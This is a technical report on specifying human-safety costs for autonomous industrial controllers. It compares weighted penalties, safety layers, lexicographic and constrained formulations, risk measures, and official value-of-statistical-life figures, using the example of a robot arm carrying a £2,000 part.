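# Specifying human-safety costs for autonomous industrial controllers

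## Controllers, cost functions and safe states

An industrial controller is the hardware or software that chooses a machine's or a plant's next action from sensor readings. Many controllers follow rules that an engineer wrote in advance. Others score possible actions with a cost function and take the one with the lowest score. When such a controller runs a machine near people, its designers have to decide how heavily to weigh an injury against a scrapped part, a damaged machine or an hour of lost production. They can write that weight into the cost function as a number, or leave it out and give separate equipment the power to stop the machine.

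### Fixed logic and optimisation

In a robot arm's control loop, sensors report the position of the joints and of nearby objects, a computer works out the next movement, and command signals go back to the motors and to the gripper or welding torch at the end of the arm. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace-safety regulator's manual for its inspectors, describes arms this way. It also covers mobile robots, which carry goods around a site and steer past obstacles. In a chemical plant, the sensors read temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, and the commands open valves and start pumps.

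Fixed logic ties a reading directly to an action. The simulated acetone plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) runs largely on fixed logic. Every minute, for example, one of its eight control loops compares the reactor temperature with its target and changes the heating in proportion to the gap, with an extra correction that grows while the gap lasts. The plant also has eleven interlocks, which are if-then rules for dangerous conditions. When the reactor reaches 348 K, an interlock cuts the heating and starts emergency cooling. It stays active until the temperature has fallen below 345 K and a reset has been requested. The rule does not depend on the price of acetone. Anyone with the table of interlocks can work out in advance what the plant will command at 348 K.

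With an optimising controller, the engineer defines what counts as a good outcome and the controller calculates which actions to take. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026) gives the example of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. Recycling more gas through the reactor can raise the yield, but processing the recycled gas takes a lot of energy. The most profitable fraction to recycle is somewhere in between and changes with the price of energy. The controller can adjust to that change without an engineer writing a rule for it.

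A full cost function can be quite short. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) sets out the one for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that control engineers have long used as a test case. It has four terms:

$$\text{cost} = 0.0536\,W_{\text{compressor}} + 0.0318\,\dot m_{\text{steam}} + \text{material lost in the purge} + \text{material lost with the product}$$

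The two coefficients are the dollar prices of a kilowatt-hour of compressor work and a kilogram of steam. The reactor limits of 150 °C and 2,895 kPa are constraints outside the sum, which the controller must respect while it minimises the cost. The sum has no term for people. This is reasonable enough for a benchmark that tests optimisers, but an operating point gets the same score whether the area around the reactor is empty or a maintenance crew is working there.

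Mobile robots are a closer case, because their cost functions include a term for collisions. *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* documents a program that chooses paths in Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package. The program randomly varies its last plan to produce, by default, 1,000 candidate paths. It simulates each candidate for 2.8 seconds, scores it with a weighted sum, and blends the candidates so that those with the lowest scores count most. In the default settings, following the planned path and approaching the goal each have a weight of 5, and a collision adds 1,000,000 to the score.

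That last figure is a penalty added to the cost when something unwanted happens, and it does not look like an estimate of harm. An alternative obstacle term in the same documentation has a default collision cost of 100,000, and a sample configuration sets it to 10,000. The number apparently just has to be large enough to outweigh the other terms. The penalty also applies to obstacles in general, so hitting a stack of cartons adds as much to the cost as hitting a person. That works for a warehouse robot whose only aim is to hit nothing, but it does not help a controller choose between actions that would all damage something.

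### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, lists crushing, cutting, electric shock and fire among its examples. A machine's moving arm is a crushing hazard even when the room is empty. Harm is what happens to somebody, and severity is how bad that harm is. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, describes a European scheme with four grades of severity, from injuries that first aid can treat to death. Probability is how likely the harm is, and IEC's *risk* (2013) defines risk as the combination of probability and severity.

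The definition leaves open how to combine them. Robot-safety practice uses a lookup table. In the method that OSHA reproduces, an assessment team rates each task by the severity of the possible injury, how often a worker is exposed, and whether the worker could sense and avoid the danger. The three ratings give a risk level, which determines how reliable the safeguards have to be. An optimiser needs a number in the same units as the other terms in its cost function, so it cannot directly use a risk level such as "high".

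ISO's machine-safety standards used to count damage to property, such as a ruined part, as harm, but no longer do. ISO (1999), a machine risk-assessment standard, defined harm as injury or damage to "health or property". The later standard, ISO 12100, defines it as "physical injury or damage to health" (quoted in Warren Forensics, *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). ISO (2010) accordingly excludes risks to property, domestic animals and the environment from the standard's scope, and the draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2025), keeps the exclusion.

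A machine-safety assessment under the current standard covers injuries but not money, and the Tennessee Eastman cost function includes only money. Each is coherent on its own, but neither sets a rate of exchange between injuries and money. A controller that has to choose between protecting a person's hand and protecting a part needs either such a rate or a rule that makes the rate unnecessary.

### Inside the cost function or in a separate safety layer

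A cost function can give people priority by penalising contact with a person much more heavily than contact with a carton. The controller can then respond by degrees, taking a wider path or slowing down early when a person is probably but not certainly nearby. However, any finite penalty implies a price of injury, the amount of money or output that would offset one injury in the cost function, and the designer may never have worked it out. A constraint avoids this price by forbidding certain states outright, but it is still part of the optimiser and relies on the same sensors and the same model of the machine.

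That reliance can be dangerous when a sensor is faulty. One of the faults that Vyas and Mercangöz inject into their plant makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The pressure loop, which has a setpoint of 3.0 bar, would then drive the true pressure towards 4.2 bar while the sensor reading appeared normal. A cost function computed from that reading would also miss the excess pressure. The simulation's interlocks use the true pressure, and the first acts at 4.00 bar.

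The priority can also be placed in a safety layer, which is equipment or software separate from the optimising controller that can block or replace its actions. The interlocks are an example. In the simulated plant, each command passes through a fixed sequence. The control loops make a request, a supervisor (here a language model) may change a target or start a standby pump, and then any active interlock substitutes its own command. The supervisor cannot change the interlocks' thresholds or bypass their commands. However, the layer controls only the command, so a faulty vent valve may still pass too little gas when an interlock commands it fully open.

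Nav2 also has a safety layer. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes a program that sits between the path-chooser and the wheels and reads the sensors directly, bypassing the cost calculation. The user draws zones around the robot. If more than a set number of sensor points fall inside a zone, the robot slows or stops, and if several zones trigger together, it takes the most drastic response. The monitor runs on an ordinary processor and has no safety certification, so it illustrates the arrangement more than it replaces certified hardware. For hardware, OSHA defines a limiting device as one that stops all robot motion and is independent of the control program. A steel block that physically prevents the arm from moving past it meets this definition.

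A safety layer still involves a trade-off, which a person makes when choosing the size of the zone and the number of points. A larger zone protects people better but stops the robot more often for a passing trolley. The person makes this choice beforehand, in a form that others can inspect, and the optimiser cannot change it when a valuable part is at stake. European law supports this approach. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Safety functions are those whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping when a gate opens. The machine may not change those limits in any way that could create a hazard, and the ban explicitly covers the learning period.

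### The arm and the £2,000 part

Suppose a robot arm is moving a part worth £2,000, and the part will be scrapped if the arm stops partway. During the movement, a sensor gives an ambiguous signal, and the probability that a person is within reach of the arm is $p$. If someone is there and the arm continues at full speed, the probability of injury is $q$. The controller can continue at full speed, slow down or stop.

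| Action | Nobody within reach (probability $1-p$) | Somebody within reach (probability $p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Part finished on time | Part finished on time; injury with probability $q$ |
| Slow down | Part finished late | Part finished late; injury with a probability below $q$ |
| Stop | £2,000 lost for nothing | £2,000 lost; injury avoided if the arm halts in time |

Real installations offer much the same options. OSHA describes speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows when a worker crosses an outer boundary and stops before the worker can reach the hazard. The two probabilities also correspond roughly to the ratings in the risk assessment, $p$ to exposure and $q$ to the worker's chance of not getting out of the way.

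If the arm continues after a signal that someone may be present, the chance of an injury is $p \times q$, where $p$ is the chance that someone is there and $q$ is the chance that the arm would then injure them. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that $p$ is 1 in 100 and $q$ is 1 in 10. Continuing would cause an injury once in 1,000 signals on average. Stopping every time would scrap 1,000 parts, worth £2 million, and in about 990 of those cases nobody would have been there. Engineers call these needless stops, or spurious trips in process plants. Whether the arm should stop at these odds depends on how serious the injury is compared with the loss of the part, and on whether that comparison should be made in money at all.

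Every working machine poses some risk to people. No sensor can bring $p$ down to exactly zero, since scanners have blind spots and people climb over fences, so a controller that stopped the arm whenever $p \times q$ was above zero would never let it run. European Union law permits some remaining risk. It requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, to minimise the risks, then to add protective measures, and finally to tell users about the risks that remain.

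Stopping a machine or plant is expensive and can also hurt people. In the simulated acetone plant, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when nobody intervened, at a total loss of $399,000 under the assumed prices, or about $22,000 a stop. OSHA warns that an arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line loses pressure, so cutting the power to a hydraulic arm does not guarantee safety. An arm that freezes while it has someone pinned against a fixture leaves them pinned. Restarting can be dangerous too, because a technician may have to enter the cell to clear a ruined part. The studies from Sweden and Japan that OSHA cites found that many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and repair, when workers are inside the arm's reach.

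A safe state is a condition of the machine or plant in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. It does not necessarily mean that the machine is stopped and without power. The European Union requires that a piece held by a machine must not fall when the power fails, so many grippers need a way to keep holding it. It also requires that an emergency stop, which a person triggers, halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk are exempt from having one.

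A safe state can leave part of a plant running, as in the reactor simulated by Vyas and Mercangöz. When the pressure reaches 4.00 bar, an interlock cuts the heating and opens the hydrogen vents but leaves the feed running, because the reaction absorbs heat and the incoming feed helps carry away the excess. At 4.35 bar, a further interlock stops the plant but limits the feed to 40 per cent instead of shutting it off. The thresholds were set for the simulation without a formal hazard study, although the chemistry behind them is ordinary.

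The arm with the £2,000 part is a deliberately easy example. Its brakes hold, its gripper keeps its grip, and nobody is hurt if it stops in time, so the only loss from stopping is the part. For a real arm, whether these assumptions are true depends on how the stop is designed, including whether the motors stay powered while the arm is stationary.

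## Mathematical results on ranking injury above financial loss

### The threshold in a weighted sum

The simplest way to rank injury above the £2,000 part is to give each a number and add them up. Let $L$ be the loss if the arm stops, and let $W$ be the weight that the cost function puts on one injury, in the same units. As before, $p$ is the chance that someone is within reach and $q$ the chance of injury if so. Stopping costs $L$. Continuing costs $pqW$ on average, so a controller that minimises the average cost stops when

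$$p > \frac{L}{qW}$$

When $q$ is 1 in 10, a weight of £2 million puts the threshold at $p$ = 1 in 100. Raising the weight to £20 million lowers the threshold to 1 in 1,000, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who knows $L$, $q$ and the value of $p$ at which the arm stops can calculate $W$, which is the implied price of injury. Suppose an engineer finds that the arm stops too often and raises the threshold from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. The price of an injury has just fallen from £2 million to £1 million, although the engineer may have thought of the change as tuning a sensor. An error in $q$ has the same effect, because only the product $qW$ matters. (What governments and surveys say $W$ should be is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

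Adding the option to slow down changes when the arm stops. Suppose that finishing late costs £200 and that slowing cuts $q$ to 1 in 100. At $p$ = 1 in 100 and $W$ = £2 million, continuing and stopping both cost £2,000 on average, but slowing costs only £400. Slowing is now the cheapest action for any $p$ between about 0.1 and 9 per cent. The arm therefore stops only once $p$ reaches 9 per cent, rather than 1 per cent, although the weight on injury is unchanged.

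Many cost functions have terms that are not in pounds, which makes it harder to see the price they put on an injury. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, argues that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only sets a rate of exchange with the other terms. A coefficient also does not specify the level of safety the designer wants, so the designer has to run the system, look at the result and adjust. In the paper's example, which concerns network size rather than safety, it took five rounds of adjustment to reach a target of 50 per cent. Such trial and error is tolerable for network size, but much less attractive when each trial has to reveal how often a machine injures people.

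### When a finite penalty is enough

For a fully predictable machine, a finite penalty can put people strictly first, even though the threshold never reaches zero. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The designer names a set of failure states, such as contact with a person. Some other states lead to failure whatever the controller does, for example when an arm is already moving too fast to brake in time. The remaining states, from which the controller can avoid failure forever, form the viability kernel.

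Massiani and colleagues proved that if the time between leaving the kernel and failing has an upper limit, there is a finite threshold for the failure penalty. With any penalty above that threshold, every optimal controller that starts inside the kernel stays there and performs its task as well as the best controller under an outright ban on failure.

This does not contradict the threshold formula. In a deterministic system, each plan is certain either to fail or not to fail, so the controller never has to weigh a chance of failure. The gain from a failing plan is limited, and a penalty larger than the maximum gain always outweighs it. The cost function still implies a price for injury, but the controller can never gain that much by injuring someone.

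The size of penalty needed depends heavily on how much the controller discounts future rewards. Learned controllers usually maximise a sum of rewards in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a bound for this case. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. Let $H$ be the largest number of steps between such an irrecoverable state and the safety violation. After the violation, the controller receives $-C$ at every step for ever.

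An unsafe action can at best earn the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalties begin. A safe action earns at least the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. Add up the discounted rewards for each action, cancel the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the safe action turns out to be better whenever

$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H} C$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

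If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $H$ = 100, the per-step penalty $C$ must exceed about 1.7 when $\gamma$ = 0.99 and about 37,600 when $\gamma$ = 0.9. The equivalent single penalties, applied at the moment of the violation, are about 173 and 376,000. If the controller acts 100 times a second, 100 steps last one second. A controller with $\gamma$ = 0.9 therefore gives almost no weight to an injury one second away, and only an enormous penalty can make up for that.

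The same exponential growth appears in an example that Massiani and colleagues work out by hand. A robot on a shelf loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains one point per unit of time while falling off. With their settings, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one time unit. By their formula, it must exceed about 295 if the fall lasts five. They conclude that it is better to penalise the earlier of two linked failures. For the arm, that would mean penalising being too close to a person to brake in time, as well as contact.

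The penalty needed to prevent failure also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the target at any speed, it could collect reward even after failure had become unavoidable, and the penalty had to be 111, against a reward of 1. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136. Engineers often add such terms to help a controller learn, and each addition can make an existing penalty too small.

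These bounds also assume that the controller has found the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) and that its model of the machine is correct. Thomas and colleagues extend their proof to an imperfect model that predicts a set of possible next states, provided the set always includes the true one and the controller plans for the worst of them. Their algorithm instead averages over the predictions, because planning for the worst seemed too cautious and hampered learning. In simulated running and hopping tasks, it had fewer violations than the comparison methods, but the proof does not cover this version.

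### Penalties when the outcome is uncertain

The arm's sensor gives a probability, so its designer cannot rely on a deterministic result. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a sufficient penalty when actions have random effects. They start with a chain of four states in which every step carries a penalty of 1. An unsafe state ends the run after one step, and the goal ends it after two. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only 1, the best policy is to enter it, because that ends the run sooner. Once that penalty exceeds 2, the best policy is to go to the goal.

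Their general formula, which they call the Minmax penalty, sets the reward for an unsafe state below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a run. $K$ measures controllability, which is how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. In the chain without randomness, the rewards range from −1 to 0, $D$ is 2 and $K$ is 1, so the penalty is the −2 found above. As the effects of actions become more random, $K$ falls towards zero. At $K$ = 0.1 the penalty must be ten times as large for the same $D$, and at zero no penalty helps because the controller's choices don't affect the chance of ending safely.

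The paper also states the converse, that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. This seems too strong, because if the safe goal is nearer than the unsafe state, the best policy is safe even without a penalty. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is sufficient, but not always the smallest that would work.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. That minimum can be above zero, because a penalty cannot remove a risk that every available action carries. In one of their tests, an agent starts next to lava on a grid, and random moves sometimes replace the moves it chooses. When random moves were more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still fell into the lava more often.

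They also tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with a robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazard. They compared it with an ordinary learning algorithm and two algorithms that limit harm, with the limit set to zero. All three still collided with hazards fairly often. The Minmax version collided much less often and still learned to reach the goal, though it earned less reward. The method is easy to apply because it estimates the penalty from values that the learning algorithm already computes. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, a later paper by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), describes the penalty as just the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values of any state.

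*The Weakest Link* (2026), which applies infinite penalties to training language models, shows when they work. If the best policy's score stays finite as the penalty grows without limit, that policy must enter the penalised region with probability zero. But if no policy can avoid the region completely, every policy scores minus infinity, and a one-in-a-billion risk of injury is rated the same as a certain injury. This is the arm's situation if stopping also carries some small risk, such as a dropped load.

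### Lexicographic ordering

Lexicographic ordering avoids this problem by keeping two scores. The controller first compares actions by the probability of injury, and considers money only if the probabilities are equal. It therefore chooses a one-in-a-billion risk of injury over a certain injury, as it should, and never accepts a higher risk in exchange for more output.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, showed which assumption about preferences leads to ranking injury above financial loss. They start from expected utility theory, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying four axioms can be expressed as maximising the average of a single number. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

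Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of one particular outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble among safe outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes are finishing a part, scrapping it and injuring someone. Continuity requires some probability of injury at which a gamble between finishing and injuring is exactly as good as scrapping. Under Safety First, the gamble is better than scrapping when the probability of injury is zero and worse at every probability above zero, so no probability makes the two equally good.

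Because of that jump, no single number can represent the ordering. If finishing scores 1, scrapping 0 and injury $-W$, then a gamble between finishing and injury, with injury probability $x$, scores $(1-x) - xW$. This equals the score for scrapping when $x = 1/(1+W)$. That probability is positive for any finite $W$, so there is always a point of indifference between the gamble and scrapping, which Safety First rules out. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that two numbers are enough. Each safe outcome scores $(0, u)$, where $u$ is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome scores $(-1, 0)$. The average of the first number is minus the probability of injury.

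In their illustration, a robot at one position can go left or right. Going right offers more reward but also more risk, so the robot goes left. At another position both directions are equally risky, and it takes the one with more reward. They also proved that lexicographic problems, like ordinary ones, have a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting state. The proof requires the controller to discount every score over time, including the safety score. The plain probability of injury has no discount, so it does not quite meet this condition.

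Under this ranking, any difference in risk, however small, overrides all output. If stopping is safer than continuing by one chance in a trillion, the arm must stop, whatever the part is worth. The estimates of $p$ and $q$ are far less precise than that, so sensor noise would determine the choice in most cases. Two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the second score would hardly ever count. A factory run this way would produce nothing unless producing happened to be the least risky option. Shakerinava and colleagues limit the method to aims that cannot be traded off, and say that such cases may be less common in practice.

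The usual reply is to allow some slack. The controller finds the lowest achievable risk, keeps every action whose risk is within a set margin of it, and picks the cheapest of those. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Kyle Wray and others that works this way. Slack makes the method usable, but it brings the trade-off back in a less visible form. At $p$ = 1 in 100, the arm's three actions cause the following:

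| Action | Injuries per 10,000 signals | Cost per signal, apart from injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | £2,000 |
| Slow down | 1 | £200 |
| Continue | 10 | £0 |

With a slack of 1 injury per 10,000 signals, the arm slows down, which causes one more injury than stopping would and saves £18 million. The rule would allow the same extra injury to save £18, because it does not take the size of the saving into account.

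Slack can also make the controller's choice depend on options it does not use. With a slack of 9, the arm may cause at most 9 injuries per 10,000 signals, so it slows down. If a fault makes stopping impossible, the lowest achievable risk rises from 0 to 1 and the permitted risk rises from 9 to 10, so the arm continues at full speed. A designer can prevent this by measuring the slack from zero risk, but the slack is then a fixed limit on risk and the method is no longer really lexicographic.

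Another approach approximates the ordering with finite penalties. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the penalty by a constant for each successively worse kind of behaviour. If an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.1 and the multiplier is 100, the penalty is 10 for passing through a bad region and 1,000 for the worst kind. Their proofs assume a deterministic system, in which the multiplier is the number of extra steps the robot will take to avoid a bad region. In a factory, the levels might be lateness, scrap, machine damage and injury. The ranking would hold only if no plan could avoid more than 100 cases of machine damage by allowing one injury.

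### Limits on expected harm

A designer who does not want to set a price can set a limit instead. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a machine by its possible states, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a cost for each step. The constrained version keeps a separate total for harm and limits its average. In the notation of Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, the controller looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

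$$\min_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $J_C$ is the expected total harm and $\kappa$ is the limit.

Suppose the limit for the arm is 5 injuries per 10,000 signals, and that for now it can only stop or continue. Continuing every time would cause 10 injuries. The cheapest policy within the limit is to continue on half of the signals, chosen at random. Optimal policies for constrained processes often have to be random in this way, which may be hard to defend to a worker who was injured because the random choice was to continue.

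To solve such problems, many algorithms fold the limit back into the cost. They minimise

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - \kappa)$$

and adjust $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, upwards while the policy causes too much harm and downwards while it causes less than the limit. The final $\lambda$ is the amount of money that one more permitted injury would save. Economists call this a shadow price. Park, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates*, use shadow prices directly as penalty weights in controlling a small power grid, so that the most restrictive constraints count most.

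For the arm, permitting one more injury per 10,000 signals would let it continue on 1,000 more of them, saving £2 million in parts. The limit therefore implies a price of £2 million per injury, the same as the weight at the start of this section. If the arm can also slow down, the cheapest permitted policy becomes a random mixture of slowing and continuing, and the price falls to about £222,000. The price falls even though the limit is unchanged, because slowing down makes injuries cheaper to prevent. A limit fixes how much harm is acceptable and lets the price vary, while a weighted sum does the opposite.

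Massiani and colleagues show that finding the right $\lambda$ once and then using it as an ordinary penalty can fail when the permitted risk is above zero. At £2 million per injury, stopping and continuing have the same penalised cost for the arm. Every policy from always stopping to always continuing therefore minimises that cost, so minimising it does not single out the policy that continues half the time. In their own small example, the correct policy takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time, but every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent has the same score in the penalised problem.

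The constraint's guarantee is also only statistical. Bloor and colleagues point out that it bounds the average over many runs, so a violation can still occur on any particular run. They consider this insufficient for most engineering systems, where a temperature limit, for example, has to hold at every moment, including while the controller is still learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* makes the same criticism and instead requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which it enforces with a filter that overrides unsafe actions. This report covers that method with the trials of learned controllers. The requirement can be met if the possible disturbances have known bounds and some action always keeps the machine safe within them. The arm's designer cannot impose it as long as every action leaves some chance of injury.

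The chance constraint lies between these two positions. It requires the machine to be within its limits with probability at least $1-\delta$ at each step. Small risks can add up over many steps. If $\delta$ is one in a million and the controller acts ten times a second, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 3.6 per cent an hour. Some of the methods that Bloor and colleagues review keep the plant back from the limit by a margin, known as a backoff, that depends on how uncertain the predictions are. This is probably closer to what a cautious operator already does by hand.

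### Risk measures for rare, severe harm

Many small harms and one catastrophe have the same average if their totals match. Suppose one policy causes a minor injury, scored at 1,000, on 1 shift in 100, and another causes a death, scored at 1 million, on 1 shift in 100,000. The expected harm is 10 per shift for both, so neither a weighted sum nor a limit on expected harm can distinguish the two policies.

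Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst outcomes. If the designer picks a level of 99 per cent, CVaR is the average over the worst 1 per cent of cases. Bloor and colleagues describe its use in inventory management, where limiting CVaR greatly reduced the worst losses and often lowered average profit only slightly.

For injuries, a level of 99 per cent may not be nearly extreme enough. In the example above, both policies have a CVaR of 1,000 at that level, because the second policy's rare death is averaged with many shifts on which nothing happened. At 99.9 per cent, the second policy's CVaR rises to 10,000 while the first's stays at 1,000. The second policy's CVaR reaches the full 1 million only at 99.999 per cent. An engineer estimating that figure by simulation would see an average of one death in about 100,000 shifts, and would need many times that number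 of shifts for a stable estimate. The simulation would also have to reproduce whatever rare combination of events causes the death.

The designer should also apply CVaR to harm separately from money. If the two are combined in one total, a few expensive plant stops can make up the worst 1 per cent of outcomes and exclude the injuries. Even when CVaR covers only harm, methods based on it still generally permit failures on individual runs, as Oh and colleagues note.

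### Prioritised constraints in predictive control

Bloor and colleagues describe model predictive control as the most established of the advanced control methods in the process industries. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to plan a series of moves, carries out the first and then plans again. It can include limits on pressure, temperature or speed directly as constraints. If a disturbance makes it impossible to respect them all, the optimisation has no solution and the controller has no next move to send.

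Engineers deal with this by making some constraints soft. A soft constraint may be broken, but the cost function charges for the amount. The form of the charge matters. Suppose an arm's cost is $(v-3)^2$, so that production is best at a speed $v$ of 3 metres per second, and the limit near people is 1. A charge proportional to the excess speed, $\rho \max(0, v-1)$, gives these results:

- With $\rho$ = 2, the arm moves at 2 metres per second and breaks the limit.
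- With any $\rho$ above 4, it moves at exactly 1 metre per second.

Mathematicians call the penalty in the second result exact because, although finite, it gives the same answer as a hard constraint. The critical value of 4 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. A penalty on the square of the excess is never exact in this example. Even with a coefficient of 100, the arm still exceeds the limit, moving at about 1.02 metres per second, because the first small excess adds almost nothing to the cost.

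The multiplier changes with the situation. If the best speed for production became 5 metres per second, the multiplier would rise from 4 to 8, and a previously exact charge of 6 would no longer keep the arm within the limit. The designer must therefore choose a charge that exceeds the multiplier in every situation the controller might meet, including unusual ones, which are the hardest to check.

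A controller with several soft constraints can rank them by solving a series of optimisation problems. It first finds the smallest possible violation of the limits that protect people. Holding that result fixed, it minimises violations of the limits that protect equipment, and finally it minimises cost. Alternatively, it can solve a single problem that gives each higher priority a much larger penalty, as Leahy and colleagues do. This is faster to compute, but the ranking again depends on the penalties being large enough.

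This is a lexicographic ordering, but it largely avoids the objection about tiny differences. All plans that keep the arm at or below 1 metre per second have a violation of exactly zero, so they tie on the first priority and the controller can choose among them by cost. Ties are common because the limit divides speeds into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a probability of injury varies continuously. The disadvantage is that the ordering gives no credit for going slower than the limit, even when that would cost very little.

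A further problem arises if the plan covers less time than the arm needs to brake, because the controller may then detect the conflict too late to avoid it. The ranking still makes the controller minimise the violation, but by then someone may be within the braking distance.

### What the designer still has to choose

None of these methods produces a ranking from nothing. They differ in which numbers the designer supplies and in where a price of injury appears:

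| Method | What the designer supplies | Implied price of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The weight $W$ | Equal to $W$ in every decision |
| Finite penalty in a deterministic system | The failure states, and a penalty large enough for the rewards and time to failure | Finite, but never worth paying if the model is right |
| Lexicographic ordering | The order of priorities and any slack | None without slack; with slack, it varies with the options |
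| Constrained process | The limit $\kappa$ and the period it covers | The multiplier, which varies with the options |
| Conditional value at risk | The level, and scores for harms of different severity | Depends on the limit or weight put on the measure |
| Prioritised soft constraints | The order, the limits and a measure of violation | Hidden in where each limit is set |

Several of these choices involve a period of time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy can stay safe from there with probability $1-\delta$ for $T$ steps. This definition is practical for a machine whose behavior is uncertain, but the mathematics does not determine $\delta$ or $T$. A risk that looks negligible over ten seconds may be unacceptable over a worker's career.

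The designer also has to decide what counts as an injury. Most of the results above divide outcomes into safe and unsafe, without distinguishing a bruise from a crushed hand. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which would treat breaking a vase and hitting a baby as equally bad. They suggest smaller penalties for less serious harms, which would again require a scale of severity. A strict ordering needs such a scale too. If bruises count as unsafe, the arm must give up any amount of output to avoid the slightest chance of a bruise. If they do not, it may cause any number of them to save a part.

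## Surveys and official figures for the value of preventing injury

Governments also have to weigh injury against cost when they decide whether to install a crash barrier or adopt a safety rule, and some publish the weights they use. A designer could use one of these as the weight $W$ on injury. Economists developed the figures from surveys and wage statistics to judge policies, which differs in some important ways from choosing a machine's next movement.

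### What the value of a statistical life measures

The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. In an example from OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, people would pay an average of $50 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 of them would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million, although nobody in the group has put a price on any individual's life.

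In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts measured the loss by the victim's expected earnings. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that many people thought this understated the loss, because we don't value our family and friends mainly for what they earn.

### Asking people what they would pay

In a stated-preference survey, researchers describe a small reduction in risk and ask respondents what it is worth to them. They may ask for the most a respondent would pay, or whether the respondent would vote for a programme at a given cost. They may also offer several programmes that differ in cost, risk and cause of death, and use the choices to estimate how much people would pay to reduce risk. Surveys can reach people of all ages and let researchers specify the exact size of the risk, but their weakness is that respondents don't have to pay.

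The amounts people say they would pay also often fail to rise in line with the reduction in risk. Someone who would pay £50 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 should pay nearly £150 to remove a risk of 3 in 100,000. If they offer £50 for each, the first answer implies a value of £5 million and the second about £1.7 million. Economists call this scope insensitivity, and the US Department of Transportation considers that surveys have not consistently overcome it.

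The British value depends on a 1997 survey about road accidents, which critics consider old and too small, according to the Economics Observatory. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, describe its method, which splits the trade-off between money and risk of death into easier steps. In a simplified example, a respondent would pay £5,000 to avoid a broken leg and would also accept a 1 in 200 risk of death to avoid it. Together the two answers imply a value of £1 million, and misjudging either one changes the result in proportion.

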